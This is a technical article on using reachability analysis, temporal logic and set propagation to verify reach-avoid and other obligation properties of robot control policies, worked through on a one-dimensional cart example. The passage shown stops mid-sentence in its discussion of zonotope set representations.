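# Reachability analysis for verifying reach-avoid and other obligation properties of robot policies

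## Robot policies, reachable sets and the obligation class

Reachability analysis is a family of methods for computing every state that a dynamical system can reach from a given set of starting states. The methods can also work backward, computing every starting state from which the system is sure to reach a given target set. Roboticists mainly use them to prove properties of a policy, the rule that maps a robot's state or observation to a control input. The typical property is reach-avoid, which requires the robot to reach a goal region and keep out of a forbidden one.

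Reachability analysis grew out of hardware and software verification. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, trace it to model checking, the automatic proof of requirements for systems with discrete states, which began in the early 1980s and is now standard in the hardware industry. Researchers extended the idea to continuous systems in the 1990s, and the first tools that could handle nontrivial continuous dynamics appeared in the early 2000s. Many robot policies are now deep neural networks, and Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, review the common criticisms that these networks are hard to interpret, generalise poorly to unfamiliar situations and can fail on adversarial inputs. Nobody can check such a policy by reading it, so any proof has to be about its behaviour.

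### The closed loop

Write x for the robot's state (positions, velocities and whatever else matters), u for the control input, and d for the disturbance, a bounded input that the policy does not control, such as wind or sensing error. The physics gives x' = f(x, u, d), where x' is the rate of change of x. The policy π supplies u = π(x). Put one into the other and you get the closed loop:

x' = f(x, π(x), d), with d(t) in a bounded set D at all times.

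The policy is now part of the dynamics, so the system consists of a state, an equation and an outside input with known limits. Althoff and colleagues study systems of this kind. They also assume that each starting state, together with each disturbance signal, produces exactly one trajectory, because otherwise "the state at time t" would not be well defined.

Real controllers are digital, so the equation above is an idealisation. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) works with the sampled version, in which the network computes a new input only at times t₀, t₀ + Δt, t₀ + 2Δt and so on, and the robot holds that input constant in between. During each control cycle, the robot follows x' = f(x, u, d), where u is fixed and depends on the state at the last update. Treating the held input as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero makes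 each cycle an ordinary reachability problem. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) considers the limit as the control period shrinks to zero, which gives the continuous equation again. A proof about the continuous loop does not automatically cover a controller that updates ten times a second, because between updates the robot uses an input computed from an earlier state.

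A cart on a rail is small enough to work by hand with every method. Its position is x, and it obeys

- dynamics x' = u + d, with |d| ≤ 0.1;
- policy π(x) = −x, so the closed loop is x' = −x + d;
- initial set X₀ = [0.8, 1.2];
- goal A = [−0.3, 0.3];
- forbidden region B = {x ≥ 1.5};
- horizon T = 2, the length of time over which the property has to hold.

Position can be read in metres and time in seconds. The policy pushes the cart towards zero, harder the further away it is. Its formula is −x, which a tiny neural network computes exactly as max(0, −x) − max(0, x), where max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit (ReLU) that many real networks use. We want to establish whether every run enters A within two seconds and whether every run stays below 1.5. The cart's equation of motion can be solved exactly by hand, so the cart is a good check on methods meant for robots whose equations nobody can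 solve that way.

### Why testing leaves gaps

We can test the policy in simulation by starting the cart at 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and so on, and adding random pushes. A single run that enters B shows that the policy fails. If every run succeeds, the policy could still fail in a case we didn't test, because the interval [0.8, 1.2] contains uncountably many starting points, each with infinitely many possible disturbance signals. A bound on how fast neighbouring runs drift apart could cover the untested cases, but that requires sensitivity analysis as well as testing.

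Even a large batch of simulations can leave gaps that matter. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulate a system with three state variables and four modes. Each mode has its own equations, and the system switches between modes when it crosses certain thresholds. Of 5,000 runs from random starting points, under a disturbance between −0.25 and 0.25, only 6 reached the second mode. At that rate, a batch of 500 runs has roughly a 55 percent chance of never reaching that mode, in which case it would miss any failure that occurs only there. Chen and Sankaranarayanan also mention more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations failed to expose a safety violation that a more exhaustive search found quite easily.

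### Reachable sets and their approximations

Reachability analysis deals with all the runs at once. Let ξ(t; x₀, d) be the state at time t of the run that starts at x₀ under the disturbance signal d. The forward reachable set at time t is

Reach_t(X₀) = { ξ(t; x₀, d) : x₀ ∈ X₀, and d(s) ∈ D for all s ∈ [0, t] }.

The reachable tube over [0, T] is the union of these sets over all t from 0 to T. For the cart, the reachable set is [0.8, 1.2] at time 0 and a different interval at each later time. The tube is the set of all positions that runs pass through during the two seconds. It doesn't record when a run is at each position, which doesn't matter for checking whether a run ever touches B but can matter if the cart has to be somewhere by a deadline.

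Backward analysis starts from the goal (or from the danger) and asks which states lead there. For a reach-avoid task the interesting object is the backward reach-avoid set:

{ x₀ : for every d there is a time s ∈ [0, T] with ξ(s; x₀, d) ∈ A, and ξ(τ; x₀, d) ∉ B for all τ ∈ [0, s] }.

*Reach-Avoid-Stabilize Using Admissible Control Sets* (2025) gives nearly the same definition, except that the control is not fixed, so a state counts as good if some control could achieve the objective despite the disturbance. This is useful for designing a controller, but it is a weaker result for an existing policy, which may still fail from a state in that larger set.

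Manganaris and colleagues recommend the forward set for checking a system from one specific "worst-case" initial set, and the backward set for finding out in general which states are safe to be in. For the cart, the forward computation covers only starts in [0.8, 1.2], while the backward computation would also give an answer for a cart starting at 1.4 or −2.

In general, no algorithm can compute these sets exactly. For many types of system, whether a trajectory can reach a given state is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly in finitely many steps for every system of that type. This can be true even when the dynamics are simple. Chen and Sankaranarayanan cite a result by Asarin, Maler and Pnueli that the problem is already undecidable for systems with three state variables whose state space is divided into polyhedral regions, with a constant velocity in each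 region. Restricting the problem to a finite time horizon makes it decidable in some cases, but not all.

So people compute approximations whose error always falls on a known side. An over-approximation contains the true set. An inner approximation, which Althoff and colleagues call an under-approximation, lies inside it. If an over-approximation of the cart's tube misses B, the true tube misses B too. A method is sound if it never declares a property proved when the property is false of the model, and this reasoning is sound however crude the over-approximation is.

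A crude over-approximation may also make the analysis inconclusive. Chen and Sankaranarayanan show this with an automated insulin pump. They computed over-approximations of a patient's blood glucose over 24 hours for two settings of the control algorithm. For one setting, the computed set stayed below 260 mg/dl, which proves the bound. For the other it did not, so the analysis could not establish the bound. The true glucose levels might exceed 260 mg/dl, or the over-approximation might be too loose, so this result does not show that the second setting is dangerous.

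Soundness is defined relative to the model, so a proof applies to the real cart only if the model's assumptions hold. If a gust pushes the cart with a force of 0.2, the theorem for |d| ≤ 0.1 is still true, but it does not apply to that cart.

### Always, eventually, until

"Reach the goal and avoid the obstacle" is loose English, and it turns out to have more than one meaning. Temporal logic pins the meaning down. Its formulas describe a run, which for now is an infinite sequence of states, and three operators do most of the work:

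- □p ("always p") holds if p is true at the present moment and at every later one.
- ◇p ("eventually p") holds if p is true now or at some later moment.
- p U q ("p until q") holds if q becomes true at some moment, and p is true at every moment before that.

Here A means "the state is in A", and B means "the state is in B". The formula □¬B requires the robot never to enter B, and ◇A requires it to reach A eventually. The formula ¬B U A requires the robot to reach A eventually and to stay out of B until it does, so a robot that avoids B forever but never reaches A does not satisfy it.

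Signal temporal logic (STL) is the variant for real-valued signals in continuous time. It attaches a time interval to each operator, and its basic statements are inequalities about the state. The cart's task is written in STL as ◇_[0,2](−0.3 ≤ x ≤ 0.3) ∧ □_[0,2](x < 1.5). STL also has a numerical score, called robustness, that measures how strongly a signal satisfies or violates a formula.

### The hierarchy of Manna and Pnueli

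The traditional classification divides such requirements into safety properties, which say that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which say that something good eventually happens. In *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, Manna and Pnueli (1990) found liveness too coarse a category because it doesn't distinguish a good thing that has to happen once from one that has to happen infinitely often. They instead classify properties by what you can learn from the finite beginnings of a run.

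A safety property requires every finite prefix of a run to pass some test. The standard example is □¬B, which the robot violates irreparably as soon as it enters B. Any violation of a safety property therefore shows after finite time. A guarantee property, such as ◇A, requires at least one finite prefix to pass the test, so any success shows after finite time. The negation of a safety property is a guarantee property, and vice versa.

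Obligation properties are what you get by combining these two kinds with "and", "or" and "not". Manna and Pnueli show that every such combination can be put into one canonical form, a conjunction of clauses:

(□p₁ ∨ ◇q₁) ∧ (□p₂ ∨ ◇q₂) ∧ … ∧ (□pₙ ∨ ◇qₙ).

Each p and q may refer to the present and past of the run but not to its future. The name "obligation" fits because the clause □p ∨ ◇q is equivalent to "if p ever fails, then q happens at some time", so the system is obliged to make q happen only if p fails.

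The classes above obligation are recurrence, persistence and reactivity. Recurrence (□◇p) covers tasks such as visiting two offices again and again forever. Persistence (◇□p) covers tasks such as eventually settling near a point and staying there. Reactivity consists of the Boolean combinations of recurrence and persistence properties, and it includes everything that temporal logic can express.

The simplest obligation property in robotics is ◇A ∧ □¬B, which requires the robot to reach A eventually and never enter B. Its canonical form has two clauses, each with one disjunct that is always false: (□false ∨ ◇A) ∧ (□¬B ∨ ◇false). It is not a guarantee property, because after any finite part of a run the robot could still enter B. It is not a safety property either. A run that stays outside both regions forever violates it, but no finite part of that run is enough to establish the violation,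 because the robot could still reach A later.

The other example is a delivery robot under the rule "if the parcel is ever picked up, it is at some time delivered", which is the single clause □¬pickup ∨ ◇delivery. A robot that never touches the parcel satisfies it. So does one that registers a delivery first and picks the parcel up afterwards, which is presumably not intended. Manna and Pnueli therefore require a delivery that has a pickup in its past. The repaired formula is still an obligation, because the canonical form allows references to the past, but it guarantees only one delivery after the first pickup. A robot that handles an endless stream of parcels needs "every pickup leads to a delivery", □(pickup → ◇delivery), which is a recurrence property.

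The obligation class seems to cover a good share of what people want to specify. *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, a documentation page for the temporal-logic software library Spot, classifies 55 specification patterns that Dwyer and colleagues published in 1998. Of these, 40 are obligations: 37 safety properties, 1 guarantee and 2 that are neither. Of the other 15, 12 are recurrence properties. The patterns were written with software in mind, so the proportions for robots may well differ.

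### Two readings of reach-avoid

Papers define reach-avoid in different ways. Under one definition, the robot must avoid B until it reaches A, and its behaviour afterwards does not matter. *SCRAMPPI* (2026), which plans robot motions so that a recovery manoeuvre is always available, uses this definition, requiring the robot to reach the recovery target within the horizon without entering the avoid set before arrival. The basic reach-avoid problem in *Reach-Avoid-Stabilize Using Admissible Control Sets* and the backward reach-avoid set defined above follow the same convention.

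In temporal logic this is ¬B U A, which is a guarantee property even though it requires the robot to avoid B. Once the robot reaches A, having been outside B at every earlier moment, the run has succeeded and no later event can undo it. Manna (2009) lists "until" among the guarantee formulas in *CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #5*.

The second reading is ◇A ∧ □¬B, which requires the system to reach A and never enter B, before or after. This is the obligation from the previous section, and it is what Manganaris and colleagues mean when they describe reach-avoid as eventually reaching one region and always avoiding another. *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) calls it "reach always-avoid" and treats it as a separate problem. In *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games* (2009), Margellos and Lygeros formulate a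 hybrid in which the system must be in the target exactly at the final time T, without passing through the avoid set at any time up to T. Arrival then coincides with the end of the run, so the formulation doesn't need to specify whether the system may enter B afterwards.

The second reading implies the first, but the reverse fails whenever a robot can pass through the goal and keep moving. For example, a worse policy could swing the cart through zero and back out past 1.5 within the two seconds, which satisfies ¬B U A but violates ◇A ∧ □¬B. The first reading is probably right for a drone that lands and switches off. If a robot keeps moving after it reaches its goal, a proof of the first reading doesn't cover what it does afterwards, which may be the behavior someone was worried about.

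With a fixed horizon, the two readings no longer differ in class. In discrete time with a horizon of N steps, "A within N steps" means that the state is in A now, or at the next step, and so on up to step N. "Never in B within N steps" means that the state is outside B now, and at the next step, and so on up to step N. Manna notes that a statement about one particular step, such as "p holds at the next step", is equivalent to a □ formula and also to a ◇ formula. Both classes are closed under "and" and "or", so the bounded forms of both readings are safety properties and guarantee properties at once. A finite beginning of the run is enough to show whether either one holds or fails. If the cart's controller updates every half second, five sampled states are enough to evaluate either formula at the sampling times. In continuous time both formulas are also decided by t = T, but a checker has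 to account for infinitely many moments.

The class label therefore matters only for unbounded time. The two readings still differ at any horizon. For example, a run that reaches A at step 2 and enters B at step 3 satisfies one reading but violates the other.

### Where reachability sits among verification methods

Manganaris and colleagues use Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy to sort methods for verifying learned robot policies into three groups. They put reachability analysis in the middle group, which corresponds to the obligation class.

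Discrete-abstraction methods can verify more properties than reachability analysis, including all the temporal properties above. They replace the continuous world with a finite number of cells and then apply classical model checking. But the number of cells grows very quickly, and Manganaris and colleagues consider the assumption that a discrete model can represent the environment faithfully "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases". Certificate functions cover a narrower range of properties than reachability analysis, mostly staying inside a region or settling down to an equilibrium, but they scale well and can work without an explicit model of the system. A certificate is a single function of the state whose existence proves the property. For example, a barrier function shows that the robot never crosses from a safe region into an unsafe one.

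Reachability sits in the middle of the classification because a reachable set can be used to check whether the robot is ever in a region and whether it is always outside one, and obligations are combinations of these two kinds of property. The classification is reasonable, but Manganaris and colleagues themselves say that many methods blur its boundaries, and they describe work by Hashemi and colleagues (2023) that uses reachability tools to verify more general STL formulas. They also classify "eventual stability" as a guarantee property, whereas Manna and Pnueli would call it persistence.

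The bigger caveat is that set propagation, the most direct way of computing forward reachable sets, is mostly restricted to finite horizons, according to Chen and Sankaranarayanan. The classes are no longer distinct at a finite horizon. Chen and Sankaranarayanan suggest this restriction may be tolerable because failures often appear within a known time if at all, and a model with uncertain, drifting parameters may not be valid over an infinite horizon anyway. Still, checking ◇A ∧ □¬B over two seconds proves the two-second version of the formula, and the "always" in the unbounded version needs a further argument.

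## What it takes to prove "avoid", "reach" and their combinations

The cart's reachable set has an exact formula, so we can try every proof rule on it before any approximation comes in. Solving x' = −x + d gives

x(t) = e^(−t) x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−(t−s)) d(s) ds.

The first term is the starting position, shrinking as time passes. The integral adds up the pushes, with old pushes counting for less than recent ones. It is largest when d stays at 0.1 throughout and smallest when d stays at −0.1, so it ranges over ±0.1(1 − e^(−t)). For starts between 0.8 and 1.2 this gives

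Reach_t = [0.9e^(−t) − 0.1, 1.1e^(−t) + 0.1].

The set is [0.8, 1.2] at time 0, about [0.231, 0.505] at time 1 and about [0.022, 0.249] at time 2. Both ends move left throughout, so no run goes above 1.2, and at time 2 every run is inside A = [−0.3, 0.3]. The cart therefore completes its task, and a good method should be able to prove it.

### Avoid: the tube has to miss B

"Avoid" holds if an over-approximation of the tube over [0, T] does not intersect B, because the over-approximation contains the true tube. If it does intersect B, this proves neither that "avoid" holds nor that it fails, as with the insulin pump. To prove that the policy fails, you need either an actual run that enters B or an inner approximation that intersects B, because each point of an inner approximation lies on some actual run.

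The tube has to cover the time between sampling instants as well. Suppose the forbidden region were a thin strip from 0.77 to 0.79, and the cart's exact set were computed every half second. The set is [0.8, 1.2] at time 0 and [0.446, 0.767] at time 0.5, and it keeps moving left after that. All the sampled sets miss the strip, yet every run crosses it. Reachability tools avoid this mistake by computing, for each time step, a set that encloses every position the robot could occupy during that step.

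### Reach: the whole set inside A at one moment

To prove "reach", it is enough to find a single moment t* no later than T at which the over-approximated set lies wholly inside A, because every run is then in A at t*.

A set that only overlaps A does not prove "reach". The cart's set at time 1 overlaps A, but the run that starts at 1.2 under a steady push of 0.1 is still outside A, at 0.505. If the set is an over-approximation, there may be no real run in the overlapping part. The cart's exact set first touches A after about 0.81 seconds and first fits inside it after about 1.70 seconds, so this rule can prove "reach" for the two-second deadline but not for a deadline of 1.5 seconds.

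Both rules use over-approximations, so one forward computation can be used to check both halves of a reach-avoid task. The tube must not intersect B up to t* if the robot only has to avoid B until it reaches A (¬B U A), or over the whole horizon if the robot must never enter B (◇A ∧ □¬B).

### When runs arrive at different times

The rule for "reach" is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the cart could have a narrower goal, [0.4, 0.6]. Every run starts at 0.8 or above, ends below 0.25 and moves continuously, so every run passes through this goal. But Reach_t has width 0.2 + 0.2e^(−t), which is always more than 0.2, so it never fits inside the goal. The fastest runs leave before the slowest arrive. A tighter approximation can't help, because the exact set fails the test.

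Splitting the initial set can fix this. We can divide [0.8, 1.2] into four pieces of width 0.1, each with its own arrival time. Runs from [0.8, 0.9] all lie between 0.42 and 0.58 at 0.53 seconds, and runs from [1.1, 1.2] are all in that range at 0.83 seconds. Runs from the two middle pieces arrive between those times, so four proofs, one for each piece, cover all of X₀.

But the disturbance also spreads runs out, and splitting X₀ does not reduce that spread. For the goal [0.48, 0.52], even runs from the single start 0.8 are spread over 0.075 when their midpoint reaches 0.5, nearly twice the goal's width. A proof can instead stop following each run once it arrives. Runs that have not yet arrived lie between 0.52 and 1.1e^(−t) + 0.1, and none remain after about 0.97 seconds, which proves "reach". An algorithm that does this may drop only states that are certain to have arrived, and must over-approximate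 the rest. If the robot must also stay out of B after arrival, the check against B still needs the full tube, including the dropped runs.

*Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kochdumper and Bak, 2023) uses a more general fix. It stores each reachable set as a zonotope, a symmetric polytope in which every point is a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with weights between −1 and 1. Most of the weights identify the starting state and inputs that led to the point. When part of the set lies outside the goal at some moment, the verifier finds the combinations of starting state and inputs that may have led there, then removes any that are certain to reach the goal at another moment. If none are left, the property holds.

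Their example is a mobile robot that must visit one region within four seconds and a second region exactly six seconds later, while avoiding a third region throughout. Its reachable set never lies wholly inside the first region, so a check on whole sets fails however finely you compute them. Their verifier took 2.89 seconds to prove that the robot completes the task.

### Clauses with "or"

Obligation properties are conjunctions of clauses □p ∨ ◇q. The "and" between clauses is easy to handle because a verifier can prove each clause separately. The "or" inside a clause is harder. If some runs satisfy only □p and the others satisfy only ◇q, every run satisfies the clause, but neither □p nor ◇q holds for all runs. The arrival-time problem has the same structure, since "eventually" is an "or" over moments.

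For example, require the cart to stay above 0.35 for the first second or else to drop below 0.2 by time 2:

□_[0,1](x > 0.35) ∨ ◇_[0,2](x < 0.2).

An undisturbed run from 0.8 is at 0.294 after one second, so it violates the first disjunct. A run from 1.2 under a steady push of 0.1 never gets below 0.249, so it violates the second. Splitting X₀ settles the question for some starting positions but not all. From 1.0, the cart can be as low as 0.305 at time 1 or as high as 0.222 at time 2, so it can violate either disjunct depending on the pushes.

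A verifier can handle this by attaching a small automaton to the robot to track each run's progress on the clause. The automaton needs three states, "p has held so far", "p has failed and q is still due", and "q has happened". Manganaris and colleagues describe such automata as a standard way of writing specifications. The clause holds if no run is in the state "q is still due" at the end of the horizon. The cart enters that state only if it is at 0.35 or lower at some moment in the first second. From there, even a steady push of 0.1 leaves it at 0.192 or lower at time 2, which is below 0.2. So every run satisfies the clause.

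However, the automaton adds switches to a continuous system, and Kochdumper and Bak point out that reachability analysis of the combined system is difficult and often gives very conservative results. Their method tracks initial states and inputs instead. They tested it on HEAT02, a benchmark with 1,000 state variables, with a clause requiring one variable to stay above 0.07 from time 3 to time 4 or to fall below 0.07 at some time between 4 and 6. Neither condition holds for the whole reachable set, but every initial state that violates one satisfies the other, and the verifier proved the clause in 52.8 seconds. When they moved the deadline from 6 to 5, the clause became false, and the verifier took 50.8 seconds to find a run that violates it.

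### Signal temporal logic on reachable sets

The same ideas extend to STL, whose formulas can nest "always" and "eventually". *Formal synthesis of closed-form sampled-data controllers for nonlinear continuous-time systems* (2020) notes that the semantics of STL applies to a single run and does not carry over directly to a set of runs. Roehm and colleagues had proposed reachset temporal logic in 2016 to get around this. Its basic statement is that all states in the reachable set satisfy some inequality, either at one moment or throughout one time step.

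An STL formula translates into "ands" and "ors" of such statements. With one-second steps, "eventually in A within two seconds" becomes an "or" of five statements: the set is inside A at time 0, or throughout the first step, or at time 1, or throughout the second step, or at time 2. For the cart, the last one is true. "Never in B" becomes an "and" of the corresponding five statements about missing B.

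If the translated formula is true of the reachable set, every run satisfies the original. The converse can fail for two reasons. Dividing time into steps introduces some imprecision, which vanishes as the steps shrink. Testing whole sets also discards information about which run satisfies which part of the formula, and smaller steps do not recover it. In Kochdumper and Bak's tests, the original translation proved none of the six true benchmark formulas, while their version with tracking proved all six.

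Their verifier also chooses its own step size, which removes much of the manual tuning. It starts with one step as long as the horizon and halves the step each round. In every round it tries to prove the formula, and if that fails it looks for a run that satisfies the negation. Their implementation is for linear systems, but they expect the approach to carry over to nonlinear and hybrid systems, where the computations are harder.

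Backward reachability can also be used to design controllers for STL specifications. *Continuous-time control synthesis under nested signal temporal logic specifications* (2023) uses two kinds of backward set. The first contains the states from which some input reaches a region within the time limits, so "eventually" is achievable from these states. The second contains the states that reach the region whatever the input. "Always" is achievable from the states outside this second set when the region to be reached is everything outside the permitted region.

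### From a finite horizon to all time

These proofs cover only the time up to T, but the unbounded formula ◇A ∧ □¬B has no deadline. A proof that the robot reaches A by time T also proves ◇A. Proving □¬B needs an invariant set, which no run can leave after entering it. If the computed set at some moment lies inside an invariant set that does not intersect B, and the tube up to that moment does not intersect B either, the robot never enters B.

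The cart's goal A is invariant. Whatever the disturbance, the cart moves left at x = 0.3 and right at x = −0.3, at a speed of at least 0.2 in both cases. All runs are inside A at time 2, so they stay there and never enter B. For a general clause □p ∨ ◇q, every run must by time T either have satisfied q or have kept p true and entered an invariant set on which p holds.

An invariant set can sometimes prove "avoid" without propagation. The interval [−0.1, 1.2] contains X₀ and does not overlap B, and no run of the cart can leave it. Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe deductive methods that search for such sets automatically, but consider the methods quite limited in the kinds of system they can handle.

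The reduction to a bounded horizon can also fail for "reach" properties. For example, under x' = x, every run that starts in 0 < x₀ ≤ 1 reaches the goal x ≥ 1 after ln(1/x₀) seconds, but that time grows without limit as x₀ approaches zero. No single deadline works for all starts, so no bounded-horizon proof exists.

### Where no algorithm can always answer

The undecidability result for piecewise-constant velocities concerns hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with switches between modes. Its difficulty comes from the switching alone. Chen and Sankaranarayanan note that nonlinear dynamics make the problem undecidable even without switching. For linear systems over a finite horizon, the problem is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement in number theory, is true. The problem is also decidable for some classes of hybrid system that restrict both the motion and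 the switches, such as initialized rectangular automata, but many systems of practical interest do not meet those restrictions.

A sound verifier for general hybrid systems therefore has to fail on some inputs, either by giving no verdict or by running forever. For the linear systems that Kochdumper and Bak study, this can happen only when the reachable set lies exactly on the boundary between satisfying and violating the formula. Suppose the cart has to be in a goal at time 2, and the goal's upper edge is exactly 1.1e^(−2) + 0.1, the upper end of the reachable set. The property is true, but any error in the computed upper end, however small, makes the computed set extend beyond the goal. Kochdumper and Bak consider such cases rare in practice, which seems right for a robot whose specification includes some margin.

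### Working backward

A verifier can also start from the goal, by computing the set of states from which the policy succeeds under every disturbance and checking that it contains all of X₀. This set needs an inner approximation, because an over-approximation could include failing states that are in X₀. To prove that the policy avoids B, the verifier computes the set of states from which at least one disturbance leads into B and checks that none of them is in X₀. This set needs an over-approximation, because omitting a dangerous state could hide a failure.

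*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) calls these the "must" set, from which every run ends up in the target, and the "may" set, from which at least one does. Confusing them can hide a possible failure. Suppose the cart must not be at or below 0.1 at time 2. If it starts at 1.0, it can end up anywhere between 0.049 and 0.222, so it may fail. But it is certain to fail only if it starts at or below 0.1. Someone who checked X₀ against the "must" set of the forbidden region would find no overlap and wrongly declare the cart safe.

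For the cart's original task, the exact formula gives a backward reach-avoid set of about [−1.578, 1.5), which contains X₀ with a margin. A cart starting at 1.4 succeeds, but one starting at −2 might not, because a steady push of −0.1 would leave it at about −0.357 when time runs out. A solver can compute sets like this from a value function, without an exact formula.

### Forward or backward?

*Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* (Mitchell, 2007) shows that if "avoid" has to hold for every possible input, forward sets, forward tubes, backward sets and backward tubes all lead to the same conclusion, as long as the sets are checked at every moment of the horizon. This result applies to a robot with a fixed policy because its only remaining input is the disturbance, so in principle the direction can be chosen for convenience.

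Only the backward tube always correctly determines whether some choice of input can keep the robot safe. The corresponding forward sets show, for each unsafe state separately, whether some input keeps all runs away from it. That same input may steer runs into a different unsafe state, so a favourable result for every unsafe state does not prove that any single input keeps the robot safe.

One of Mitchell's examples also shows the arrival-time problem in backward reachability. A point moves left at a speed between 1 and 3, depending on the input, and the target is [−1, 0]. From any start x > 0, every run enters the target by time x. But the starts from which every run is inside the target at a given time t form the interval [3t − 1, t], which is empty once t exceeds 1/2. A verifier that checks each time separately can therefore certify only starts up to 0.5, while the backward tube contains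 every positive start because it allows runs to arrive at different times.

The two directions also differ in how errors grow. The cart's policy pulls neighbouring runs together, so over two seconds a numerical error shrinks to about 0.135 of its size going forward and grows about 7.4-fold going backward. An error of 0.01 in placing the edge of A becomes 0.074 in the set of good starts. Mitchell concludes that backward computation is likely to be numerically ill-conditioned for strongly contracting systems. His example is a toggle circuit, a component of digital counters, which earlier work had verified by forward reachability. Errors in that circuit could grow by a factor of e^1000 or more going backward. Running a forward algorithm on the time-reversed equations does not help, because the ill-conditioning comes from the set being computed, whichever algorithm is used.

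This is awkward for robotics, since a policy that steers reliably to a goal will often make its runs converge. The effect is harmless for the cart, but it's a good reason to compute forward in time when a policy has fast, strongly damped dynamics and a long horizon.

### Meeting in the middle

Backward computation is also hard for neural policies because it requires finding which inputs to the network could have produced a given output. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) proposes using it only for the last part of the horizon. The strategy, FaBRe, divides a horizon of T steps into F forward steps and B backward steps (here B is a number, not the forbidden region). To prove "reach", it computes an over-approximation forward from the initial set and an inner approximation backward from the goal, then checks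 that the forward set at step F lies inside the backward one. To prove "avoid", it computes over-approximations forward from the initial set and backward from the forbidden region, then checks that they do not intersect.

The evaluation that the proposal described as ongoing has since appeared in the March 2026 paper on FaBRIC, as the strategy is now called. FaBRe used the "must" set as the backward set for both the goal and the forbidden region, which is wrong for "avoid" in the way the cart example showed. The later paper corrects this by defining a separate set for each.

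To get an inner approximation, Akinwande and colleagues first compute a box that is certain to contain the backward set. They then look for a smaller box inside it, in one variant by sampling points and testing where they go. They accept the smaller box only if its over-approximated forward image lies inside the target, so the backward proof relies on the forward containment rule. They compared their method with BURNS, which Sidrane and Tumova (2026) developed for the same purpose. In their own reimplementation, BURNS found larger inner sets than their method on TORA, an easy cart benchmark, but found no usable set on the two harder benchmarks, a car and an aircraft.

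The baseline for the combined strategy was the forward-only method from *Verifying Nonlinear Neural Feedback Systems using Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2026). A single forward run checks both properties, whereas FaBRIC needs separate runs for "reach" and "avoid". The table shows times in seconds for the largest network on each benchmark, and the last column is the sum of the two FaBRIC runs.

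| Benchmark | Steps (forward + backward) | Forward only | FaBRIC, reach | FaBRIC, avoid | FaBRIC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA (cart) | 15 + 5 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 25.6 |
| Unicycle (car, 4 state variables) | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 |
| Attitude (aircraft, 6 state variables) | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 |

On the car, the combination is more than seven times faster than the forward method for either property alone and about 3.7 times faster for both. On the aircraft, it is faster for "avoid" but slower for "reach", and it takes about twice as long to prove both. On TORA, it is slower. Akinwande and colleagues interpret these results as showing that the combination helps once problems become hard, but the full reach-avoid proof got slower on the aircraft, which is the hardest of the three by running time. The results probably depend a good deal on how the horizon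 is divided. Akinwande and colleagues chose the division by hand, with at least three quarters of the steps forward, and left finding the best one to future work.

FaBRIC also works in discrete time, so its "avoid" proof covers the robot only at the sampling instants. A robot could cross a thin forbidden strip between two of these instants and still pass.

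## The case for set propagation: enclosing every trajectory

A simulator computes a single run step by step. Set propagation also advances in time steps, but each step takes a set containing every state the robot could be in and computes a set containing every state it could be in next. Althoff and colleagues describe the method as an extension of numerical integration whose solutions are sets instead of numbers.

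Developers of set-propagation tools, including Chen, Sankaranarayanan and Johnson, argue that one computation covers every behaviour of the model. The user has to supply bounds on everything uncertain and the equations of the closed loop, which are a lot to ask for. The result then doesn't depend on which starting points or gusts someone thought to test. The method is sound because each computed set contains the true reachable set by construction. The error depends on the time step and the size of the initial set. Althoff and colleagues point out that a user can in principle make both as small as necessary, splitting the initial set if it is too large.

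### The loop, step by step

Suppose the controller reads the state at regular intervals and holds the control input constant between readings. Let X_k be a set known to contain the state at the k-th reading. One pass of the loop goes as follows.

1. Enclose the policy's output: compute a set U_k that contains π(x) for every x in X_k.
2. Enclose the motion until the next reading, for every held input in U_k. This takes one set for all the states the robot passes through during the control period, and another for the states it can be in at the end.
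3. Add the disturbance, by enlarging both sets as far as any admissible disturbance could push the robot in that time.
4. Reduce the representation. The description of the set tends to get longer with every pass, so replace it with a shorter description of a slightly larger set.
5. Repeat from the end set until the horizon.

*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives the core of this loop for robots with neural-network policies. The sets for whole control periods form the tube for checking "avoid", and the sets at the ends of those periods are used to check "reach".

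If the cart's control period is 0.1 seconds, the robot holds the policy's output, −x, for that long. Without a disturbance, a cart that starts the period at x moves to x − 0.1x = 0.9x. A disturbance of at most 0.1 can shift it by at most 0.01 over the period. The end set is therefore [0.71, 1.09], and every run stays between 0.71 and 1.2 during the period.

It was easy to cover the time between readings here because each end of the interval moves in one direction. For a general linear system x' = Ax + w, with w in a bounded set W, Althoff and colleagues describe the following scheme with time step τ:

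S₀ = conv( X₀ ∪ (e^(Aτ)X₀ ⊕ τW ⊕ ε₀𝔹) ),

S_k = e^(Aτ)S_(k−1) ⊕ τW ⊕ ε𝔹.

Here ⊕ gives the set of all sums of a point from one set and a point from the other, 𝔹 is a ball of radius 1, and conv is the convex hull, the smallest convex set containing the given sets. The hull of the start set and the end set contains every straight line from one to the other. Real trajectories curve, so the ball of radius ε₀ enlarges the hull to contain them. The error ε added at each step shrinks in proportion to τ², and there are T/τ steps, so the total error over the horizon shrinks in proportion to τ.

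### Ways to store a set

Each pass multiplies sets by matrices and adds sets together, so a good representation makes these two operations cheap and exact.

An interval is a lower and an upper bound, and a box is one interval for each state variable. Boxes are the simplest choice, but they cannot express that one variable is large only when another is small.

A zonotope with centre c and generator vectors g₁, …, g_p is the set

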